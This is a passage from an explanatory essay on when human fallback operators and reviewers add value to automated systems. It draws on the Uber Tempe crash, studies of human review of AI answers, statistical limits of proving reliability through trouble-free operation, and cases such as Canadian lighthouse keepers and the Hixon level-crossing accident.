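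Finally, the person may have too little time to understand the fault. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to act the moment an alarm sounds can't prepare this way. The automatic controller may even have hidden the fault by compensating for it until the fault was beyond control.

In the metro example with an annual loss of £60 million, halving failures cuts the attendants' saving from £18 million to £9 million. If they also get out of practice and r falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the saving drops to £6 million. Passengers are still better off than before, because the losses that nobody prevents fall from £42 million a year to £24 million. Bainbridge didn't measure how fast r falls, and the size of this effect will vary from one job to another.

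### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by a division of Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timing of events.

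The car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid her with the braking its designers allowed. They had programmed it not to brake hard in that situation and relied on the driver instead.

The driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

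The driver was a trained employee who had won a performance award and had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequences. The NTSB noted that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, so a more reliable system makes its operator more likely to become complacent.

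Uber had made this worse by reducing the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash. Its supervisors also rarely looked at the videos that would have shown drivers using their phones. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor.

Uber's records also show how hard it is to measure f, the number of harmful interventions. In an earlier incident, a driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and hit a parked car instead. The intervention caused a collision but might have prevented a worse one.

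### When does it help to have a person review an AI's answers?

Reviewing an AI's output is a kind of standby duty in which the failures are wrong answers and the harmful interventions are right answers that the reviewer changes. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *r* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. If all mistakes cost the same, review improves accuracy only when

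(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *s*

In other words, *r*/*s* must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 2.3 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. At 90 percent the ratio must exceed 9, and at 99 percent it must exceed 99.

This helps explain the best-known result on the subject. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare studies with different scales. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

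One set of experiments in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. When it was classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

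More recent research has found much the same problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. People who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right, and rejected it in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong.

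Out of every 100 cases, people corrected about 10 wrong AI answers and overruled about 14 right ones. They were about 2.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one, but because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, they needed to be 3.3 times as likely to match its accuracy. These are rough averages, and in some of the datasets people who had the AI's advice may still have beaten it.

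Medical trials give a somewhat better picture of review. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians received written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Clinicians scored 75 percent with ordinary resources, 82 percent when they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85 percent when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, not significantly different from the clinicians who used it. The AI clearly raised the clinicians' scores, but there is no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI alone.

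People can also miss errors they know to look for. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases. Those whose AI advice had no planted errors scored 84.9 percent, and those whose advice had deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. The second group still caught many of the errors, though far from all. They put the right diagnosis first in 76 percent of cases, while someone who always copied the advice would have been wrong in about half.

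*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that resembles the situation of a person on standby who has got used to a good machine. Radiologists rated ten mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI that were always correct, and then 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The simulated AI was wrong unusually often, so these results don't carry over directly to hospitals.

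Review works better when the person knows something the machine doesn't. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, had 23 expert quiz players compete alongside 16 AI systems, and the combined teams did better than either people or AI alone. The teams reached the right answer in 5.5 percent of cases where neither the people nor the AI had it at first. But the organizers had chosen questions that needed both human and AI knowledge, and the AI systems were only 30 to 80 percent accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups had a similar advantage across more than 40,000 diagnoses because people and AI made different errors that partly canceled out.

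*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this idea mathematically. A team of a person and an AI that weighed all the evidence perfectly would be at least as accurate as either alone, and more accurate than both unless the AI already had all the person's information. Real people weigh evidence imperfectly, so the best choice may be the team, the person alone or the AI alone, and a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

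Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. A written medical case, for example, leaves out examining the patient and finding out what is wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight consists largely of controlled checking exercises and conceptual arguments, and that little of it covers how people oversee AI at work.

That gap matters in a dispute that began in August 2026, when the medical journal JAMA published an opinion article arguing that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at providing care, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians currently have to be in the loop. Both sides have interests at stake, since the association represents doctors and the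 article's four authors include a venture capitalist and the head of a health company (Advisory Board, 2026). The trials with written cases support the article's doubts about human review, but they provide little evidence about the rest of a doctor's work.

### Train the person, or remove the post?

If a person on standby performs poorly because they are bored, out of practice or badly equipped, the employer could fix that instead of removing the post. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator.

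Whether this is worth doing depends first on how much a perfect fallback could save, which is q × L. In the metro example with a loss of £20 million, perfect attendants would save £20 million a year. If another £2 million of training raised r from 0.3 to 0.8, they would save £16 million and cost £14 million, so training the attendants would be better than removing them. But if the trains failed only once every two years, even perfect attendants would save only £10 million a year, less than the £12 million they already cost. No amount of training could then justify keeping them unless their other duties were valuable enough.

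As machines improve, training gets harder to justify. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Keeping r high therefore costs more, while the losses it could prevent get smaller.

The speed of the failure matters too. Bainbridge thought people could shut down a process by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. Failures that take only seconds need an automatic response, whatever the cost. If that's impossible and the possible loss is unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time with responses they have practiced many times on a realistic simulator. This matters for aircraft, where pilots remain as a fallback.

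After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and stopped disabling the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the cars. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on and no reaction from the driver. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but it suggests that automatic braking would have protected her better than the driver did that night.

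Changing how people review an AI's answers may help more than general training. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), physicians scored 76 percent with ordinary access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. Everett and colleagues tested a purpose-built version on the same cases and found gains of 7 to 10 points. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a tool that helped people check documents in court cases the defendant had not contested raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by more than a quarter.

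Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which the person and the AI decide separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When the researchers recombined recorded decisions in this way, accuracy was higher than with ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points on average. But the second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, which adds to C. The tiebreaker also rejected wrong AI answers only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received the AI's advice directly. Ordinary AI advice could still be better where missing an AI error is much worse than overruling a right answer.

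Removing the reviewer makes more sense when the AI is clearly more accurate, the reviewer has no information of their own, and better procedures don't change the result. If the machine can cause physical harm, the owner also has to deal with the remaining failures, because without a fallback r is zero and the full q × L remains. An automatic brake or shutdown can reduce that loss. If Uber had taken the driver out of the car in Tempe while Volvo's automatic braking was switched off, it would have saved the driver's salary but removed the pedestrian's last protection.

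## How much trouble-free running proves that nobody is needed?

Anyone who wants to remove a person on standby has to estimate how often the machine will fail dangerously. The obvious evidence is how much the machine has been used without a serious failure. This can establish modest reliability quite quickly. When a failure could kill many people, however, gathering enough of this evidence would usually take longer than anyone can wait, so engineers also rely on arguments about the design.

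### The rule of three

Suppose a garage barrier has opened 300 times without jamming. If every opening has the same chance of a jam, *p*, and the openings are independent, the chance of *n* openings in a row without a jam is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible value of *p*, statisticians commonly ask when such a run would become a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the barrier, 3/300 is 1 percent, so the owner can claim with 95 percent confidence that it jams less than once in a hundred openings.

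The 95 percent means that a barrier worse than the limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It isn't the probability that this barrier is good, which also depends on what the owner had reason to believe beforehand. If the barrier jams once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the owner needs a test more than 50 percent longer to make the same claim.

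The rule also applies to hours of operation. A common target for critical systems is less than one dangerous failure per billion hours. Showing that a machine meets this target takes three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand running at once.

The more harm a failure would do, the longer an owner needs to run the system without one to prove that nobody is needed. In the earlier metro example, if each failure costs £60 million, the attendants stop being worth their £12 million a year once the trains fail less than once every 18 months. Four and a half years without a failure would show that. If each failure cost £6 billion, the limit would be one failure in 150 years, and the proof would take 450 years without a failure.

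The Kanazawa Seaside Line ran for thirty years without an accident before its 2019 crash. By this measure, that record alone could show only that accidents would happen less than once every ten years on average.

### Three papers on the limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not establish the reliability that aircraft and similar systems need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a firm conclusion. They assumed that the chance of failure stays constant and that the test reproduces real operating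 conditions.

Fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough, because testers tend to start by finding the faults that cause frequent failures. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

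Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that seldom have to respond. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. Some emergency devices may receive inputs nearly that rarely, but flight controls handle ten or more a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep working. They too assumed a constant failure rate and realistic testing, along with an observer who knows nothing else about the program. Under these assumptions, a program that has run for *t* hours without a failure has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of running for another *s* hours without one. It must therefore run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion.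 A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000.

These targets are not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a critical system with a failure rate of one per billion hours has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft may have many such systems.

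*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

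| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20 percent lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column gives the miles needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of that size. A company could therefore learn a lot about ordinary crashes from a few million miles, but very little about deaths. Kalra and Paddock assumed a constant failure rate for the cars and treated the human death rate as a fixed number, though it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

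They also calculated that measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Derek Jones, writing on a mailing list about system safety, called that figure silly, because 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a maker could show before mass use. By the time 100,000 cars are on the road, the public is already bearing the risk. Regulators have to decide in advance whether a new airliner type will be safe, even though most types turn out to be.

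### What has to stay the same

These calculations assume that the machine and its conditions of use don't change and that failures are independent. Strigini agrees that such assumptions are normally false but considers the result useful as a best case. If a record is too short to support a claim even under ideal assumptions, the claim is too strong.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so a strict assessor would need a long new record after every software update. Bell telephone switches in the United States had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until the collapse of January 1990, which began with a faulty update. The nine hours of trouble that day equalled 180 years of allowed downtime, although each switch was out of service for only part of that time.

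Copies of the same software can also fail together. Ten thousand machines running for a year collect almost 88 million hours between them. But if a pattern of network traffic that occurs once in ten years on average would make them all fail at once, there is about a 90 percent chance that it won't occur during the test. Adding machines doesn't help, because the test still covers only one year. Even much weaker links between failures matter. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from independence can significantly affect the conclusions.

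The record also has to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a self-driving car. The monitor can err by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one. If the log records only the total number of errors, an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

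A record collected with a person on standby is even harder to interpret, because it reflects what the machine and the person did together. If a safety driver brakes and there is no crash, the developers have to simulate what the car would have done alone, and the answer depends partly on the simulation.

### Confidence from the design

The push-button elevator of about 1900 had no long operating record, but engineers could examine how it worked. Its door interlock, which kept the car still while any door was open, had few possible states, so the Franklin Institute's committee could test it thoroughly. Builders can also add a safety margin, for example by hanging the car from more than one rope.

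Software is harder to check this way. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a small change in a program's input can completely change its output, so success in one case is weak evidence about a similar one. A programmer also can't make software "stronger" the way an engineer can choose a thicker rope.

When elevators first ran without operators, people had to rely on their design, because the long record of trouble-free running came later. At the rate of 45 billion passenger trips a year quoted earlier, elevators make three billion trips in less than a month, but they could only build up such a record without operators once passengers had begun riding alone.

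Testing was more useful for telephone exchanges, because a wrong connection did little harm and exchanges handled huge numbers of calls. AT&T could therefore compare the machines' errors and speed with its operators'. By the rule of three, 30,000 connections without an error show an error rate below one in 10,000. One operator handling 250 calls an hour would make that many connections in 120 hours. These tests were good evidence about ordinary calls but not about a fault that could block half the network.

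Metros depend more on their design, because collisions are too rare and too serious for anyone to measure their rate by trial. Railway engineers often set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate they will accept for a particular dangerous failure, and then work out how reliable each part must be. Littlewood and Strigini mention a limit of one failure per trillion hours for a safety-critical processor in urban trains. Demonstrating that on a single processor would take more than 300 million years, so engineers can design to the figure but can't confirm it by testing. Operating experience can still count as evidence, because EN 50129, a European standard for railway signaling, also allows arguments that equipment is "proven in use", according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

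Redundancy is one way to achieve a very low calculated failure rate. Suppose three programs vote on every decision, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

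Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns in well-separated hardware, but much less so for programming errors. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, and separate teams can make similar mistakes. AT&T's backup processors were even less independent, since they ran the same software as the main ones.

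A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which testing usually can't. But Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the proof itself might be wrong, or might rest on an inaccurate description of the machine and its surroundings. Computers can now check many proofs, which greatly reduces the risk of a wrong proof but not of an inaccurate description. A proof that the Yokohama train's control unit always sent the right direction signal would not have helped once the wire carrying the signal had broken.

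After that accident, six days of automatic running with an employee on board could not show that the fault was gone, because it had taken thirty years to cause a crash. The redesigned circuit was better evidence.

European railway engineers also use a comparative rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The rule needs no absolute target, but someone still has to know how safe the old system was and decide what to compare. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a new alarm misses fewer dangers than the old one but gives more false warnings, so its effect on safety also depends on how the staff respond. The comparison is particularly hard when the old system included a driver, because accident statistics seldom show the trouble a driver prevented.

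Designers have less to prove if they put the safety function in a small, separate system. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend keeping the number of interacting parts low so that engineers can analyze how they fail. Under British nuclear guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini described it, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure could support a claim of one failure in 10,000. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

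### How much prior knowledge helps

A maker who has spent years analyzing a machine already knows something about it before the road test. Zhao and colleagues account for this knowledge with conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favorable assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the assessors are 90 percent confident that a self-driving car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths per mile. In the least favorable case, there is a 10 percent chance that the car is very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds that it is safer are therefore 9 to 1, but 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1.

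The slightly worse car would have a 47 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the very safe car a 99 percent chance. Completing that distance without a death roughly doubles the odds that the car is the very safe one, to 19 to 1. The assessors can then claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required.

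If the assessors start with only 10 percent confidence that the car is safe, the same claim requires 476 million miles. In either case, no number of miles can support a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer than human drivers, because the assessors started with no justified belief about a death rate that low.

The same method can handle updates. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessors are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million. These figures also apply when the same car is moved to another city.

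The benefit of a record from an old setting eventually levels off. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has completed 200 test scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84 to about 90 percent, and further ones add very little.

A single death can outweigh assessors' strong initial belief that a car is safe, because a death is much more likely with an unsafe car than with a very safe one. After one death, the 4.7/*n* rule requires about 1.15 billion miles to show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion, even if the assessors start out 90 percent confident.

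The method is therefore only as good as the reasons for the starting belief. Those may include engineers' thorough checks of a simple safety system, or the later performance of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process alone could justify great confidence. If an assessor knows only that all ten earlier products met their target, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12. That leaves an 8 percent chance that it won't, which is far too high for a system meant to be almost perfect. Three decades later, Strigini still thinks strong safety claims are hard to prove.

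Owners can instead ask for less proof at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification may provide only about a thousand. Regulators can start by seeking confidence in only six months of flights by a small fleet, then use that record to judge the next six months with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a similar approach for self-driving cars. Expanding slowly limits the number of people exposed to an undiscovered fault, but the first passengers still take an unmeasured risk.

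## What separates the roles that ended from those that were kept?

Working machines replaced elevator operators, telephone operators, metro drivers and floor traders. To explain why these roles ended, we also need cases in which people stayed with a machine that could run alone, and cases in which an owner withdrew someone who was still needed. The features that the four kinds of machine had in common are not enough to explain it, because machines that kept their attendants may share them. For example, an office elevator can stop safely by itself, but so can the elevators in five New York subway stations that still had operators in 2023.

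### Canada's lighthouse keepers

Britain has withdrawn all its lighthouse keepers, and the United States almost all. Canada began withdrawing its keepers in 1970 but stopped partway. In 2024 it still had staff at 51 stations, 27 of them in British Columbia, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Evaluation of Canadian Coast Guard Marine Navigation* (2025). The lights and other navigation aids at all 51 run automatically.

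Canada's last lighthouse keepers stayed because people on the coast wanted them for other work. Public opposition stopped the Coast Guard from withdrawing them in 1998 and again in 2009. After the second attempt, the fisheries minister asked the Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans whether anyone else could provide the keepers' additional services. The committee met more than 240 people, and its report, *Seeing the Light* (2010), describes keepers who reported the weather to seaplane pilots and fishing crews, sheltered boaters and helped hikers. The keepers on Machias Seal Island stayed instead because both Canada and the United States claim the island.

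The committee unanimously advised the Coast Guard to halt its plan and decide station by station. The great majority of the people it heard from wanted the keepers to stay. It had no full comparison of costs and benefits, and asked the government to carry one out.

Some of what lighthouse keepers do is hard to automate. In CTV News' *Calls to keep lighthouse keepers at 2 stations on Vancouver Island*, a councillor of the Huu-ay-aht First Nations describes a keeper who saw the councillor's father capsize and called the Coast Guard, which arrived within minutes. The keeper happened to be out on the lawn, so the story shows that a keeper can save someone but not how often that happens.

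The 2025 evaluation found no clear evidence that staffing the stations supports safe navigation. Over fifty years, the Coast Guard had withdrawn keepers from most stations with little effect on mariners' safety. But the evaluators were assessing navigation and maritime trade, so they would have given little weight to the help keepers give other people, such as lost hikers.

The latest withdrawals of lighthouse keepers were mainly about safety, not how well the lights worked. In July 2024 the Canadian Coast Guard (2024) announced that it would remove the keepers from Carmanah Point and Pachena Point on Vancouver Island, where the lights had been automatic since 2003. The ground under the buildings was unstable, and a large earthquake could bring down the slope. The keepers have since left, according to the Times Colonist's *Lightkeepers moved off two Island stations*, although their union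 says officials had not researched the matter properly. The Coast Guard said the other 25 stations in British Columbia would stay staffed.

A remote post can put its holder at risk, which is a reason against keeping the post. Agarwal (2025) reported in *Death of on-duty lighthouse keeper near Prince Rupert sparks federal investigation* that a keeper had died alone on duty that April on an islet 40 kilometers from Prince Rupert.

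### Elevator operators in the deepest subway stations

Five subway stations in upper Manhattan are so deep that most riders depend on elevators. One platform is 180 feet below the street. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, proposed removing the elevator operators in 2007 and again in its preliminary budget for 2019. It dropped the second plan after the workers' union, TWU Local 100, handed leaflets to riders. The union's *Elevator Positions are Saved* calls the operators the "eyes and ears" of the stations and says they make riders feel secure.

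In June 2023 the MTA tried again, planning to move two dozen operators to cleaning work that July, according to Elevator World's *NYC MTA Plans To Reassign Elevator Operators at Deep Manhattan Stations* (2023). The MTA said it could do this because it had installed new elevators with better security and communications. Progressive Railroading reported that the work at one of the stations included cameras, a fire alarm and a system that lets riders get out during a power cut. Passengers could already press the buttons themselves, so the MTA was claiming that the new equipment had taken over the operators' residual duties.

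In *Union Fights MTA Staffing & Safety Cuts at 5 Northern Manhattan Stations*, TWU Local 100 answered that the stations can feel desolate and that riders worried about crime want to see more uniformed staff. The union also objected because many of the operators had physical disabilities that would make cleaning difficult. It is unclear whether the transfers went ahead.

### The second person on New York's trains

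Many New York subway trains carry a conductor as well as a driver. In 2025 the state legislature passed a bill, with only two votes against it, that would have required a conductor on trains of more than two cars, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. The MTA has run some trains with one person since 2005, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* (2025). One group that opposed the bill compared it to requiring an operator in every elevator.

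The governor's best evidence came from researchers at New York University, who collected data on more than 400 transit lines around the world. Only 6 percent of the lines had two operators, and the rest had one or none, according to the Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. This makes it hard to argue that a second person is indispensable, but the data don't show whether lines with two operators have fewer accidents. The researchers' project had also taken a side, as it was among the groups that thanked the governor for her veto in Reinvent Albany's *Groups Thank Governor Hochul for Vetoing Bill* (2025).

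The veto did not remove the conductors, and a union can still win through negotiation what it failed to get by law. Dieterle argues in *Why Can't New York Get Rid of 2-Person Subway Crews?* that union contracts and support from both parties will keep two-person crews for the foreseeable future.

### The crossing keeper at Hixon

In these three cases, the people who were kept may have added little. At Hixon in Staffordshire, England, the railway removed an attendant from a level crossing, and six months later an express train hit a road vehicle on the crossing.

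British law had required gates and an attendant at public level crossings since 1845. At most crossings, a mechanism linked the gates to the railway signals, so a train could not get a clear signal until the gates had closed against the road. This was very safe but kept road traffic waiting for three or four minutes, or longer for a freight train. In 1956 the chief inspecting officer of railways wrote that "if it were only a question of safety" the government would leave things as they were. But traffic was growing, wages had risen, and reliable attendants were hard to find.

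The replacement was a pair of barriers, each closing half the road, which the train itself lowered. The Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968) explains the sequence:

1. The train passes a switch on the track, placed so that the fastest train will reach the crossing 24 seconds later.
2. Lights flash and bells ring for eight seconds.
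3. The barriers take another eight seconds to come down.
4. The fastest train arrives eight seconds after that.

A fast train cannot stop in 24 seconds, so engineers did not connect the barriers to the signals. If the equipment broke down, the barriers fell and stayed down, and an alarm sounded in a signal box. The signalman there could monitor the crossing but not control it. The driver of a slow load could use a telephone beside the barrier to ask the signalman whether it was safe to cross.

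The automatic barriers at Hixon's level crossing began working in April 1967, and the attendant left in July. On January 6, 1968, a 148-foot road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer started across at two miles per hour. It needed about a minute to get clear, but the express from Manchester, traveling at about 75 miles per hour, would reach the crossing about 27 seconds after passing the switch that triggered the barriers. Although the barriers worked exactly as their designers intended, the train hit the transporter, killing eleven people and injuring 45.

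Neither the transporter's crew nor the police escorting it knew how short the warning was, and none of them noticed the sign about the telephone. A crossing keeper would have seen the transporter clearly and, with gates linked to the signals, could not have given the train a clear signal until the road was empty. Palmer and Stuart (1968), the latter also an express driver, pointed out that the driver of the express needed a mile's warning and got about 300 yards.

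The inquiry put most of the blame on the haulage company, whose directors had learned of the danger from a near-collision at another automatic crossing in 1966 and had not warned their drivers. But it also criticized the ministry and the railway, which had known since 1964 that slow vehicles might be a problem and thought a telephone and a sign had dealt with it. They had shifted responsibility for safety from the railway to road users without making sure that road users knew they now had it.

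The government did not respond by bringing back the keepers. According to Hansard (1968), permits for special loads now required the driver or an attendant to telephone the signalman before crossing, and the government planned to alter the automatic crossings throughout the country.

### Eight conditions

Together with the four main cases, these suggest eight conditions. The first seven help determine whether removing the person is justified, and the eighth determines whether it happens.

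1. The machine has a bounded task in a closed setting. An elevator serves fixed floors in a shaft that keeps almost everything else out. Lighthouses are a harder case, because they stand on open coasts and automatic lights have still done well there. A lamp does the same thing whatever sails past, so an open setting matters only if something in it can upset the task. The road at Hixon was open to a vehicle for which nobody had designed the crossing.

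2. The machine can reach a safe state by itself. A caller whom an automatic telephone exchange fails to connect can usually just try again. A lighthouse has no safe state, since a dark tower warns nobody of the rocks, but Canada still withdrew most of its keepers without much effect on safety. Radar and satellite positioning probably help to explain this, because they give many ships a second way to avoid the rocks. Hixon's barriers had a safe state for their own faults, but the approaching train had none.

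3. Failures show themselves and stay local. Passengers notice at once when an elevator stops, and the car in the next shaft keeps running. AT&T's collapse in 1990 was just as obvious but spread across the country, while the broken wire in Yokohama was a local fault that nobody noticed until the train set off backward.

4. The owner has sound evidence about the system actually in use. CME's customers could compare the pits with the computers for years, using real orders. At Hixon the evidence looked good and was nearly worthless for the danger that mattered. From 1964 to 1967 Britain's automatic crossings had one death in at most 400 crossing-years (one crossing in use for one year). Crossings with keepers had 31 deaths in about 10,600, or 1.2 for every 400. The two kinds seemed equally safe, but the record contained very few slow giants. In 1967 hauliers made only 850 journeys in the whole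 country that needed a special permit for an exceptional load.

5. A person standing by would add little. An elevator operator could do little for passengers once the car had stuck between floors. Tokyo's derailment in 2021 is a more difficult example, because an attendant would probably have noticed it before the dispatcher restored the power. A metro may still reasonably do without attendants, so this condition is a matter of degree.

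6. Someone else has taken over the residual duties, or they are worth less than they cost. Telephone companies kept some operators for information and emergencies after the switches took over ordinary calls. In Nova Scotia, which has had no lighthouse keepers since 1993, fishermen told the Senate committee that some stations should have stayed staffed and that others should get their keepers back. The federal evaluation suggests that mariners lost little safety, but it doesn't show that anyone now does the keepers' other work.

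7. People elsewhere can stop, repair and redesign the system, and they answer for it. After the Yokohama crash, there were people who could drive the trains, change the circuits and investigate. Knight Capital's staff made their firm's failure worse, so having someone available is not enough. The signalman responsible for Hixon had an alarm for broken barriers and no way of seeing that a transporter was on the tracks.

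8. Withdrawal saves money, and users, workers and the law accept it. Small American towns kept their telephone operators for decades after automatic switching worked, because the equipment didn't pay there. The two Vancouver Island lighthouses show that acceptance need not be general. The union and the local First Nation objected, but the Coast Guard had the authority to move its staff, and stabilizing the ground might have cost too much.

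The table compares each case with the conditions. The entries are rough judgments, and "disputed" means the people involved disagreed and the evidence doesn't settle the question.

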